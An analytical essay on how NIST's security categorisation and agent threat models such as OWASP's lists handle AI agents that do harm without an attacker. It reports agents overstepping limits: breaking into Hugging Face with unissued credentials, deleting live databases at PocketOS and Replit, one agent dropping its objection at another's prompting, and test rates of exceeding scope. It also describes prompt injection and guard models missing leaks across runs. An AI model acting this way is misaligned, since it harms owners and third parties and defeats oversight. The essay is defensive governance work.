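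Suppose the maintenance agent emails a supplier to say that the company will rent 200 servers for a year. The supplier buys equipment and turns away another customer. A week later a manager finds the message and withdraws the offer. The company has lost a few hours and some goodwill, while the supplier is left with the equipment. Unless the supplier sues, an assessor who looks only at the company's operations and assets would be right to call the company's loss minor.

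The availability score also misses the harm an agent could do by spending three days on things nobody wanted. It measures only how much the company would lose if the agent stopped for those three days. The low score is still useful, because it means the company can switch the agent off without losing much.

The problem also arises inside the company. The agent's credentials rate low because it handles only low-rated information, but they also give it control over the booking service and every other application it looks after, some of which may rate moderate or high.

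The federal guide by Stine and colleagues lets an assessor raise a system's level if other systems depend on it. But the booking service could run for months without the maintenance agent, so this adjustment wouldn't raise the agent's level, even though the agent can delete the booking service.

A list of permissions may also understate an agent's reach. OpenAI's agents, for instance, entered outside accounts with credentials that nobody had issued to them. The permissions a company grants are therefore a minimum estimate of what an agent can reach, and how much further it can go depends partly on its capabilities.

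### Harmless steps and harmful sequences

The company might respond by rating the agent's actions as well as its data. Suppose it gives a low rating to restarting a service, deleting a spare server and buying capacity for less than $500. Under the high-water mark, the agent's overall rating is still low.

This can go wrong when actions combine. Suppose the booking service runs on a main server and has a second server on standby. Deleting the standby does no immediate harm, because the main server is working. Restarting the main server does no harm either, because the standby takes over for a few minutes. But if the agent deletes the standby and then restarts the main server, customers can't book until it comes back, and if the restart fails there is no replacement. In symbols:

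harm(delete, then restart) > max(harm(delete), harm(restart))

An agent's actions can together do more harm than the highest score for any single action indicates. For example, forty orders of $400 each stay under a $500 per-order limit but cost the company $16,000 in total.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces the problem to how permission systems work. They typically check whether a user may take a particular action on a particular resource, without taking earlier requests into account. In Tallam's main example, an agent reads a sensitive document and then messages somebody outside the company. Both actions are allowed, but together they can leak the document.

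Tallam also describes "workflow integrity loss", in which an agent makes a series of changes to records. Each change is within the agent's authority, but together they produce a different business process from the one its user approved. Tallam considers this the agent threat that differs most from older problems of protecting stored data.

Delegation makes an agent's authority harder to establish. For example, an engineer might ask a planning agent to fix the booking service, and the planning agent might pass part of the job to the maintenance agent. Existing permission systems usually check only one member of this chain, often the most recent caller. If the maintenance agent is allowed to buy servers but the engineer is not, the engineer could end up buying them through the agent. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide permissions misuses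 them on behalf of someone with narrower ones.

Tallam proposes checking the whole chain. Let *K*₀ be the engineer's permissions, *K*₁ the planning agent's and *K*₂ the maintenance agent's. Each party may pass on only permissions that it holds itself, so the authority for this particular job is what all three have in common:

effective authority = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ *K*₂

The maintenance agent could then buy servers for a manager who is allowed to buy them, but not for the engineer. Its authority would depend on who sent the ticket, whereas an asset register lists a single set of scores for it.

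Limiting authority in this way would not prevent the outage in the booking example, because a senior engineer may be allowed both to delete the standby and to restart the main server. For such cases, Tallam adds rules that depend on what the agent has already done in the session. The paper explains the problem well but doesn't show how often real agents cause it. Tallam tested the software component that decides on permissions and left a full test with a live agent to future work.

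In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a live agent running Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Every action in all 60 runs passed its own permission check, but in 22 runs the agent disclosed more than the user had agreed to. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task made no measurable difference, leaving 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that tracked the running total of disclosure prevented all violations without blocking any legitimate runs.

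*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar result for a rule-based checker of agents' tool use. Without the rules that connect the source of data to its destination, the checker still judged single actions correctly but failed on forbidden combinations of actions.

Sometimes even a guard that sees everything an agent does in one run can't detect the problem. In another example from Pandey and colleagues, a user lets a scheduling assistant share when she is free but not why she is busy. The assistant offers ten o'clock if one of her busy slots is an ordinary meeting and eleven if it is a confidential interview, although she is free at the same times in both cases. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference between them reveals something about why she is busy.

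The rule requires any two runs with the same purpose and the same free slots to lead to the same disclosure. A single run cannot break a rule about pairs, so any alarm about a single run is a false alarm. A guard that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore misses every leak that breaks this rule.

Pandey and colleagues tested this with nine language models as guards. When the models judged the actions one by one, eight approved every step of the leaking runs in all 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, which is similar to the rate at which models mistakenly blocked harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight of the nine detected the leak every time, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials. The tasks were synthetic, so the counts don't show how common such leaks are in offices.

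### A new model with the old scores

The formula for a system's security category does not include the model behind an agent. If the company replaces the maintenance agent's model, the agent still handles the same tickets, logs, credentials and orders. A careful assessor might treat the replacement as a significant change and repeat the categorisation early, but the result would be the same because none of the inputs has changed.

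But the agent's abilities may have changed a great deal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models had to break into a simulated company network without human help. Earlier test networks contained a weakness for the models to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

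GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A maintenance agent running on the public model might make no progress against a real company. Still, the success rate on this test rose from zero with one model to 100% with its successor.

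Suppose a firewall separates the maintenance agent from the company's payroll system. When the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the company might reasonably have assumed that it couldn't get through. After an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, the company would have to rely more on the model's safeguards and its tendency to stay within its task. The agent's three scores would be low both before and after the upgrade.

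NIST's 2003 draft of FIPS 199 based its security categories on potential harm rather than on threats. Ed Roback, the head of NIST's computer security division, said this was more prudent because every federal system faces some threat and the threat changes every day (Nextgov, *NIST releases draft security standard*, 2003). On this view, a change of model belongs in the later risk assessment, where analysts consider threats and weaknesses.

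Impact levels leave out likelihood for every system, so it is reasonable that they leave out an agent's propensity, or how often it oversteps its task. Leaving out capability is harder to justify. An agent that can get through more defences can damage more systems, which increases the size of the possible harm that the levels are supposed to measure. A low impact level also leads to a lighter assessment later, so analysts may not look closely enough to notice the greater potential harm.

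An agent's propensity for harm can fall even as its capability grows. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A company that upgraded from Sol to Astra might therefore get an agent that is better at breaking into systems but less inclined to try.

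A model with a rate of zero on one test may still overstep. On OpenAI's internal benchmark for safe computer use, where lower scores are better, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%, down from 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on the website of the security company Socket, that independent tests also found GPT-6 Astra exceeding its scope. These results don't show whether the upgrade would make the maintenance agent more or less dangerous overall.

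Pandey and colleagues repeated the calendar experiment, which involved no hacking, with the model Gemma-4. Given the same task and permissions, Gemma-4 never exceeded the user's consent in 60 runs, while Qwen3-30B had 22 violations. The researchers warn that this kind of safety depends on the model and "may not survive the next model".

### Is this special to agents?

Before it had the maintenance agent, the company might have used a cleanup script, a short program that deletes any cloud service nobody has used for 30 days. The script would have had the same low scores and permission to delete the same services. It could also have done harm without any breach, for example by deleting an application that the accounts department uses only at the end of the year. If a business partner relied on that application too, the deletion would also have harmed the partner. Scores based on data have always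 understated the danger of programs with the power to act, with or without AI.

The script is easier to manage because an engineer can read its 30-day rule and work out in advance which services it will delete. Somebody wrote that rule, so even a bad deletion follows from an instruction. The idea of uninstructed action is useful only for a system that has some choice about what to do. The script also can't look for new credentials or another way into a system, as some of the agents did in the summer of 2026.

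Combinations of permitted actions also caused harm before AI agents existed, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind their proof is well established. But somebody has written down the order of a script's steps, so an engineer can check that it never deletes a standby before a restart. An agent works out the order during the job, and even with only ten permitted actions, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps, far too many for anyone to review by hand.

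The effect of replacing the model is the most specific to agents. Updating a script doesn't normally change the scores either, but engineers can compare the old and new code to see which lines changed. When the company replaces the maintenance agent's model, the agent's permissions and the surrounding code can stay the same while its behaviour changes. To find out how it has changed, the company has to run its own tests or rely on the developer's.

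## Can the existing classifications be read broadly enough to cover agents?

A defender of the three scores can agree that the maintenance agent is dangerous but blame its low score on the assessor. NIST's impact levels cover injuries and financial losses as well as damaged data, and its guide gives assessors several reasons to raise a score. On this view, a more careful assessor would have scored the agent higher, and nobody needs a new scheme.

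### Wrong actions as losses of integrity

Suppose the maintenance agent deletes a service and the customer records stored on it. NIST counts the destruction of information as a loss of integrity, and a significant financial loss is enough for a moderate score.

Stine and colleagues also take a broad view of integrity in NIST's guide to scoring. They write that a loss of integrity usually does the most harm when somebody acts on the altered information or passes it on to the public or another organisation. They warn that malicious use of write access can do "enormous harm" to an agency's mission, and that an attacker can use an agency's system as a proxy for attacking other systems. NIST was therefore concerned about harm to outsiders in 2008, although it had attackers in mind.

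Most of the recorded incidents fit the three properties if the assessor considers what the victim lost. The broad reading works well for naming such losses afterwards, especially when an agent has destroyed data.

A broad reading works less well when the agent had permission for what it did. Congress defined integrity as guarding against "improper" modification or destruction, and NIST quotes that definition in FIPS 199. But NIST replaces "improper" with "unauthorized" in its own definition of a loss of integrity. The change makes little difference with people, because someone who falsifies a record usually has no permission to do so. The maintenance agent has permission to delete services, so if it deletes the wrong one, the deletion is improper but arguably authorised.

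The defender has two decent replies. One is that the company meant the agent to delete only services that nobody needs, so it never authorised deleting one that people were using. The other is that NIST's definition of a loss of availability doesn't depend on whether the action was authorised. If customers can't reach the booking service, the company has lost availability, whatever the agent's permissions were.

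Raising the agent's own score is harder to justify. The lost records belonged to the booking service, and that service's scores already reflect their value. The agent's tickets and logs are intact, so the defender needs a rule for passing scores from one system to another.

Other harmful actions, such as the unwanted purchase of twenty servers, leave no false or missing records. The order, invoice and accounts all match, but the company has still spent money on servers it didn't want. Stine and colleagues mention "very large fraudulent transactions" as a reason to give a public website at least a moderate integrity score, but this purchase wasn't fraudulent, because the agent had permission to buy and the supplier delivered.

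The unapproved promise to a supplier is similar. Integrity includes non-repudiation, but here non-repudiation makes the company's position worse, because the email really did come from its agent and the supplier has good reason to rely on it.

A defender could go further and count any wrong action as a loss of integrity in the company's business process. This would cover the purchase and the promise, but any fault would then count, and integrity would mean little more than "the system did the right thing". This broad definition would also give security staff poor guidance. A digital signature, for example, protects a purchase order against tampering, but it would not stop the agent from placing an unwanted order.

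### Inheriting the scores of other systems

The missing rule could be that an agent inherits the highest score of anything it can reach. Stine and colleagues come close to this in their advice on access-control information, such as passwords. If access to one system could open a way into others, they tell the assessor to consider how sensitive and critical all of those other systems are, even when the first system is low-impact and its access-control information might seem to need little protection.

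This advice fits the maintenance agent better than the adjustment for systems that others depend on, because the agent's credentials give access to the booking service. An assessor who followed the advice would have had trouble leaving those credentials rated low.

The guide's treatment of shared networks is a firmer precedent. A shared network has no information types of its own, so Stine and colleagues give it the high-water mark of all the systems it supports. The maintenance agent is similar because it holds little information but can affect many systems.

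Some classifications written for agents use inheritance too. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) sort agents into three risk tiers and give a group of agents the highest tier of any member. They do this because a high-risk agent's effects can easily spread through the group to an agent that would otherwise be low-risk.

To rescore the maintenance agent, the assessor first lists what it can do to each system. Permission to delete a service lets the agent destroy data and interrupt the service, but it doesn't necessarily let the agent read anything. The agent should therefore inherit a confidentiality score only from systems whose data it can read. It should inherit integrity from systems whose data it can change or destroy, and availability from systems it can stop. For each property:

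inherited level = max(agent's own level, levels of the systems whose property the agent can damage)

Suppose the agent looks after three applications.

| System | Its scores (confidentiality, integrity, availability) | What the agent can do | Scores the agent inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking service | Moderate, moderate, high | Restart and delete | None, moderate, high |
| Year-end accounts application | Moderate, moderate, low | Restart and delete | None, moderate, low |
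| Staff newsletter | Low, low, low | Restart and delete | None, low, low |

SC maintenance agent = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, HIGH)}

The agent's overall level rises from low to high. It now gets the high baseline of controls, a more rigorous assessment before launch and closer monitoring afterwards. The company also has a reason to limit the agent's permissions. If engineers remove its permission to stop or delete the booking service, its level falls to moderate, and if they also do this for the accounts application, it falls back to low.

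Inheritance might have helped PocketOS too. Its agent would have inherited the live customer database's scores, if somebody had noticed that the agent's credential gave access to that database.

The main cost is that a great many agents would come out high. Suppose that 5% of a company's systems have a high score and that an agent can stop or alter *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of those systems is high is

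1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5% of a company's systems score high and an agent's permissions are random, an agent that can reach 10 systems has about a 40% chance of inheriting a high score. The chance is 64% for 20 systems and 92% for 50. Real permissions are not random, but an agent that works on more systems is still more likely to inherit a high score. An agent that may restart one important server would then have the same overall level as an agent that may delete every server the company rents. If a security team has 40 agents and 35 of them are high, the level doesn't help the team decide which to examine first. Liu and colleagues' method carries a similar risk, because a top score on any one of its twelve dimensions puts an agent in the top tier.

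The inherited availability score is also misleading. The company can manage without the maintenance agent for three days, so the score conflicts with its business impact analysis. A manager who relied on the score might pay for a standby copy to keep the agent running, when the company would be safer if it could switch the agent off quickly.

Inheritance also doesn't cover everything the maintenance agent can do. The agent can spend money, but the register may not include a system whose score reflects how much it could spend. If it makes a promise to a supplier, the loss falls on a business whose systems are listed in someone else's register, if they are listed at all.

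The same difficulty applies to the break-ins of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, so their sandbox would still have scored low if it inherited scores only from systems they were permitted to enter. OpenAI could instead have counted every system its agents might break into. But then the sandbox of any agent that is good at hacking and might find a way onto the internet would inherit the highest score, regardless of how well the sandbox was built.

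### Treating the agent as an employee

An accounts clerk may know few secrets, and the office can cope if she is away for three days, but she could still send the company's money to the wrong account. Her employer deals with this by checking her references, limiting which accounts she can use and having a second person approve large payments, rather than by scoring her for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Requiring a second approval is an example of separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone.

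The company could treat the maintenance agent in the same way. It would test the model before using it, give the agent only the permissions it needs, and have an engineer approve every deletion. The three low scores could then stay, because they accurately describe the agent's data and nobody would use them to decide what the agent may do. If this is right, the scores are sound, and the problem is that some organisations enter an agent in the asset register and do nothing else.

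NIST is already working on part of this approach. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series of NIST posts on agent identity, authentication and authorisation. An organisation uses these to identify the agent making a request, verify its identity and decide what it may do.

The scores of the systems an agent works on can also protect them from the agent. The booking service has a high level, so NIST's high baseline applies to it. That baseline includes separation of duties and least privilege, the rule that users get only the permissions their tasks require. If the company applies both properly, the agent can't delete the booking service without someone else's involvement, however low the agent's scores are. This is probably the best argument for the existing scheme. It also applies to the PocketOS case, where a high score for the customer database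 should have led somebody to ask why one command could erase both the database and its backups.

But the argument works only where the thing at risk has a score and the organisation in charge of the agent also controls the safeguards. A high score at Hugging Face did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. Within the company, the finance department may set its own spending limits, but these don't follow from the security scores. The agent itself is rated low, and NIST's low baseline omits separation of duties and least privilege, which begin at moderate. An organisation that relies on the baselines might therefore leave these two safeguards out of the agent's controls.

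The comparison with staff has limits. A clerk knows that she could lose her job or go to prison, but it is unclear whether anything comparable restrains an agent. An agent can also act much faster than a clerk. The deletion at PocketOS reportedly took nine seconds, so a supervisor who checks every hour would have been too late to stop it.

Separation of duties also assumes that the second person will judge independently, and a company would be unwise to assume this of two agents. If the planning agent approves the maintenance agent's deletions and both run on the same model, they may make the same mistake. During the Hugging Face incident, one of OpenAI's agents dropped its objection at another's prompting, although others refused to take part.

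Employers also score staff more than the analogy suggests. In SP 800-53, NIST tells organisations to assign a risk level to every position and set screening requirements for whoever fills it. The US government's personnel rules have long sorted positions into low, moderate and high risk according to the damage the holder could do. A company that treated its agent like an employee would therefore still need to classify the agent's role by what the agent can do in it.

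### Adding a fourth score

FIPS 199 leaves room for such a classification, because NIST lets agencies develop additional "security designators" and use them as they see fit. An agency could, for example, add a designator for harmful action and write the maintenance agent's category like this:

SC maintenance agent = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW), (harmful action, HIGH)}

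This separates the two facts that inheritance combines. The agent would be easy to do without, and it could do a lot of damage.

However, NIST doesn't explain in FIPS 199 how to define a designator, what its levels should be or whether it should affect the overall level. An agency that wanted the fourth score to determine the controls would have to change the high-water mark rule. One of NIST's aims for the standard was consistent reporting to Congress and the White House Office of Management and Budget. If every agency invented its own designator for agents, nobody could compare the results.

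Industrial security is the most developed example of adding to the three properties. Operational technology (OT) consists of programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the machinery in a power station or the heating in an office block. When these systems go wrong, they can kill people without leaking or losing any data.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) puts safety first in industrial settings, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. According to NIST, ordinary information security programmes typically focus on confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. NIST defines safety to include damage to property and the environment as well as death, injury and work-related illness.

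NIST also offers a sample table of impact levels, which organisations can adapt to their industry. It is more concrete than the table in FIPS 199 and has separate rows for people inside and outside the plant. These are five of its eight rows:

| Type of harm | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, as a share of revenue | Under 5% | Over 5% | Over 25% |
| Outage at several sites | Partial disruption, with full recovery in under an hour | Recovery takes more than an hour | Significant disruption, with recovery taking a day or more |
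| People on site | First aid or a recordable injury | Major injury or a lost workday | Death |
| People off site | No complaints | Complaints or a local effect on the community | Death or a major incident in the community |
| Environment | Small, contained release below reportable limits | Citation from a local agency | Citation from a regional agency, or significant long-term damage over a large area |

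A table like this would pick up some of the harm that the three scores miss. Suppose the company has revenue of $10 million a year. If there is no limit on the maintenance agent's purchases, it could spend more than $2.5 million, which is over 25% of revenue, so the level is high. If the bank refuses any payment that would take the agent above $20,000 a month, the agent can spend at most $240,000 a year, or 2.4% of revenue, so the level is low. The assessor reaches both results without asking what data the agent holds. But the table has no row for another company's losses, so the supplier's unwanted equipment would count only if it led to complaints, legal trouble or a loss of public confidence.

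NIST still categorises industrial systems by the three properties, without adding a fourth formal score for safety. It repeats the power plant example from FIPS 199 with the same result. It adds that assessors should consider the "system process", such as the production of a chemical. The phrase here means the physical work that the plant does, whereas "system processes" in FIPS 199 meant running programs, which NIST left out. Safety can also be used, optionally, to prioritise among systems with the same impact level.

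Most of the change is in the choice of controls. To adapt the standard baselines to a particular kind of system, NIST uses an overlay, which is a ready-made set of adjustments. NIST's *Operational Technology*, the catalogue entry for the industrial overlay, describes it as a partial tailoring of the controls for FIPS 199's low, moderate and high systems. An industrial system's three scores therefore still determine which version of the overlay it gets.

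The precedent is encouraging in some ways. It shows that NIST can adapt its method to a kind of harm that the three properties describe badly, including harm to people with no connection to the plant. It also offers a useful model for safeguards, since NIST advises assessors to consider non-digital protections, such as a valve that opens when pressure gets too high, whatever the software is doing. A spending limit at the bank could similarly constrain the maintenance agent, because it would hold even if nobody had foreseen why the agent might overspend.

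NIST also recommends keeping control systems adequately separate from safety systems, since an attacker who breaks into a combined system could gain access to both. By the same reasoning, the maintenance agent should not be able to change its own spending limit.

The comparison is weaker for predicting what could go wrong. Plant engineers can study a boiler's failures one by one, and NIST suggests adding cyber attacks and computer failures to their existing hazard analyses. Most industrial sectors had well-established safety assessments, often required by regulators, before they had to worry about hackers. The maintenance agent's owner has no such assessments to build on, and the agent can find a way to reach its goal that nobody has analysed.

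Likelihood is also difficult to estimate. For events without an attacker, NIST recommends using historical evidence, including data from the wider industry if an organisation has too little of its own. For agents, little evidence is public, and experience with last year's model may not apply to this year's.

On 21 September 2026, NIST released a draft of the fourth revision of its industrial guide, also titled *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), and took comments until 30 November. The draft covers more sectors, including water systems and freight rail, and follows the structure of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's summary of the changes doesn't mention a formal score for safety.

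### NIST's control overlays for agents

NIST plans to use the same method for AI. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a set of overlays based on the controls in SP 800-53. The announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned uses. NIST originally called the project COSAiS, but renamed it COSIS on 20 October 2026 to comply with the executive order on "super intelligence".

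The overlays for agents seem to have made little progress. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed uses: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers. By the date of the renaming, NIST had posted the concept paper and, in January 2026, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive systems, but no draft for single agents or groups of agents.

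The project's stated aim is still to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of information and users". The mention of "users" suggests some concern for people as well as data, but a supplier who receives a false promise from the maintenance agent is not one of its users. An overlay that strictly followed the three properties would also leave out some control incidents, such as unauthorised purchases.

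The framing may matter less than the controls NIST eventually chooses. If the overlay for agents follows the industrial one, it will have separate versions for low, moderate and high systems, and the maintenance agent will get the low version. That would work well if NIST put limits on spending, deletion and outside contact in all three versions, because a low score would not exempt an agent from them. If NIST reserved those limits for moderate and high systems, they would not apply to the agents with the most misleading scores.

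### Classifying by intended use

Some regulators classify AI systems by what people use them for. The European Union's AI Act has four tiers: banned uses, high-risk uses, uses that require some transparency, and everything else. The high-risk tier carries the heaviest duties and includes screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. For most systems, the tier depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

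This solves one of the problems with the three scores, because an AI system that rejects job applicants can be high-risk even if its data are secure and accurate. But it doesn't help much with an agent that acts outside its purpose. The maintenance agent's purpose is to look after a company's internal applications, which would normally put it in the lowest tier. It would stay in that tier even after deleting the wrong service or misleading a supplier, because neither action changes what the provider intended it for. The Act does require providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but mainly for systems already in the high-risk tier.

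The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so it can cover agents. Liu and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that the Act fails to consider agents because lawmakers wrote it before agents were common. But the Act puts two agents with the same intended purpose in the same tier, even if one can only read tickets and the other can delete servers.

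US bank regulators, by contrast, have left agents out. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, states that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing rapidly.

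Banks still have to manage the risk despite the exclusion. In the same footnote, the regulators write that banks should use their own risk management and governance to determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that agents remain subject to the general expectations for banks. SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the models it covers, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

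The method in SR 26-2 would need to change to cover agents. The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the likely losses on a set of loans. A bank judges a model's importance by its purpose and by how much the bank's decisions depend on its output. The regulators recognise that a sound model can be risky if somebody misuses it, and they recommend further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. This recommendation assumes that the bank decides to extend the model, but an agent can take on a new task without anyone at the bank deciding that it should.

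The regulators have said they will ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned.

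## Do threat models written for AI agents cover harm without an attacker?

While NIST works on its overlays for agents, other security specialists have published threat models for agents. A threat model is a structured list of what could go wrong with a system, who or what would cause it, and how. A classification ranks systems by how much harm to expect, without describing how that harm would happen. The booking service's classification consists of three ratings (moderate, moderate, high). Its threat model might take several pages, with entries for a thief who guesses an engineer's password and a rival who floods the site with fake bookings. An organisation can use the classification to decide which systems need the most attention, and the threat model to decide what to do about each of them.

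Threat models for ordinary software usually assume an attacker. Microsoft's STRIDE, for example, has six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorized permissions). Tampering, disclosure and denial of service are roughly attacks on integrity, confidentiality and availability. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) considers STRIDE a good starting point but too narrow for systems that make their own decisions.

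If a threat model for AI agents also left out harm without an attacker, it would miss much of what the three scores miss, including the deletions the maintenance agent made without being told to.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation known for its "top ten" lists of security risks. It released one for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduces the ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, and gives a real example for most of them.

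Five of the ten risks on OWASP's list presuppose an attacker, at least as OWASP and the security companies that summarise the list describe them. In agent goal hijack (ASI01), an attacker changes the agent's goal by planting text in an email, PDF or other content it reads, according to Aikido. An example is EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack that could extract data from Microsoft's Copilot without the user clicking anything. In agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running. Unexpected code execution (ASI05) starts with crafted prompts or poisoned inputs, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*. In memory and context poisoning (ASI06), an attacker plants false information that changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards. Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) lets forged messages misdirect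 a whole group of agents.

Accidents can resemble some of these threats. For instance, an agent can write and run a destructive command without a crafted prompt. But a team working from the threat descriptions would look for an attacker.

Other risks that can arise with or without an attacker include tool misuse (ASI02), in which an agent uses legitimate tools destructively, and identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), in which leaked credentials let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope. An attacker could cause either, but the agent at PocketOS used a credential that gave it far more access than its task required when nobody was attacking the company.

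The third is human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09). Sotiropoulos and his co-authors describe agents whose confident, polished explanations led people to approve harmful actions, and they mention no attacker. Palo Alto Networks attributes the same risk to attackers who exploit users' excessive trust. The maintenance agent could cause this kind of harm without an attacker by giving an engineer a persuasive but mistaken explanation of why a standby server is unnecessary.

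The remaining entries, cascading failures (ASI08) and rogue agents (ASI10), don't need an attacker. In a cascading failure, a false signal, which can be an honest error, passes through a chain of automated systems and does more damage at each stage. For rogue agents, Sotiropoulos and colleagues refer to "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. The rogue agents entry is the closest to the US agencies' idea of an uninstructed action.

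The maintenance agent's deletion of a service does not fit neatly under ASI10, OWASP's category for rogue agents. Palo Alto Networks defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious", but the maintenance agent is neither when it deletes a service it believes is redundant, and it conceals nothing. The deletion belongs under ASI10 only because nobody directed it, and it might fit better under tool misuse. OWASP's list deals more clearly with agents that somebody has tricked, or that have turned against their operators, than with agents that make mistakes.

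As a general remedy, OWASP recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This suits hijacked, rogue and mistaken agents alike, because a limit on deletions, for example, works the same way for all three.

### Excessive agency and the incident data

OWASP also maintains an older list, which covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind most current agents. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, directly covers mistakes that involve no attacker. It defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause may be prompt injection or hallucination, in which a model makes something up, perhaps after a harmless but badly written prompt.

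OWASP traces the vulnerability to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. In its main example, an assistant summarises a person's email using a tool that can also send messages, and an attacker uses a malicious email to trick it into forwarding private information to them. The developer could prevent this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, giving the assistant read-only access to the account, or requiring the user to press "send". Any of these would also stop the assistant from sending a foolish email when no attacker is involved.

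But OWASP judges functionality and permissions against what the task requires. The maintenance agent has to delete services and buy capacity to do its job, so its functions and permissions may not be excessive. Only the third fault clearly applies, since nobody approves its deletions. Even if a company limited every agent to the functions and permissions it needs, some agents would still be dangerous. OWASP also describes the possible effects as impacts "across the confidentiality, integrity and availability spectrum", which has no obvious place for an unwanted purchase.

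OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For the first time, OWASP had enough data to check its experts' votes against a record of what had gone wrong. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, as ReversingLabs, a security company, reports. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. OWASP gave the vote three times the weight of the incidents:

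ranking = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incident data

The project's leaders did not want one unusual year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter of the weight was enough for the data to move an entry noticeably where it differed greatly from the practitioners' judgement.

The expert ranking and the incident record were close on excessive agency. OWASP's September announcement (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who says the experts and the record agree most clearly on this risk. Bargury supports the project, so his view is not an outside check. The ranking and the record differed on other risks. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Practitioners ranked misinformation low,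 although it had many recorded incidents.

The rise to third place is good evidence that agents with too much freedom cause trouble, but it doesn't show how often they do so without an attacker, because OWASP's definition puts tricked and mistaken agents in the same category. Accidents may also be undercounted, though for a different reason than prompt injection. Vulnerability databases record software flaws, so a company whose agent deletes the wrong server has little reason to report it to them.

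Unbounded consumption, another entry that rose, is relevant to the maintenance agent's spending. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request can set off hundreds of hidden operations, including new cloud workloads, and that an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a budget just as an attacker can. He recommends limits on spending, number of steps and running time. These would stop a runaway agent, but only the spending limit would stop one that deliberately places a single order for twenty servers.

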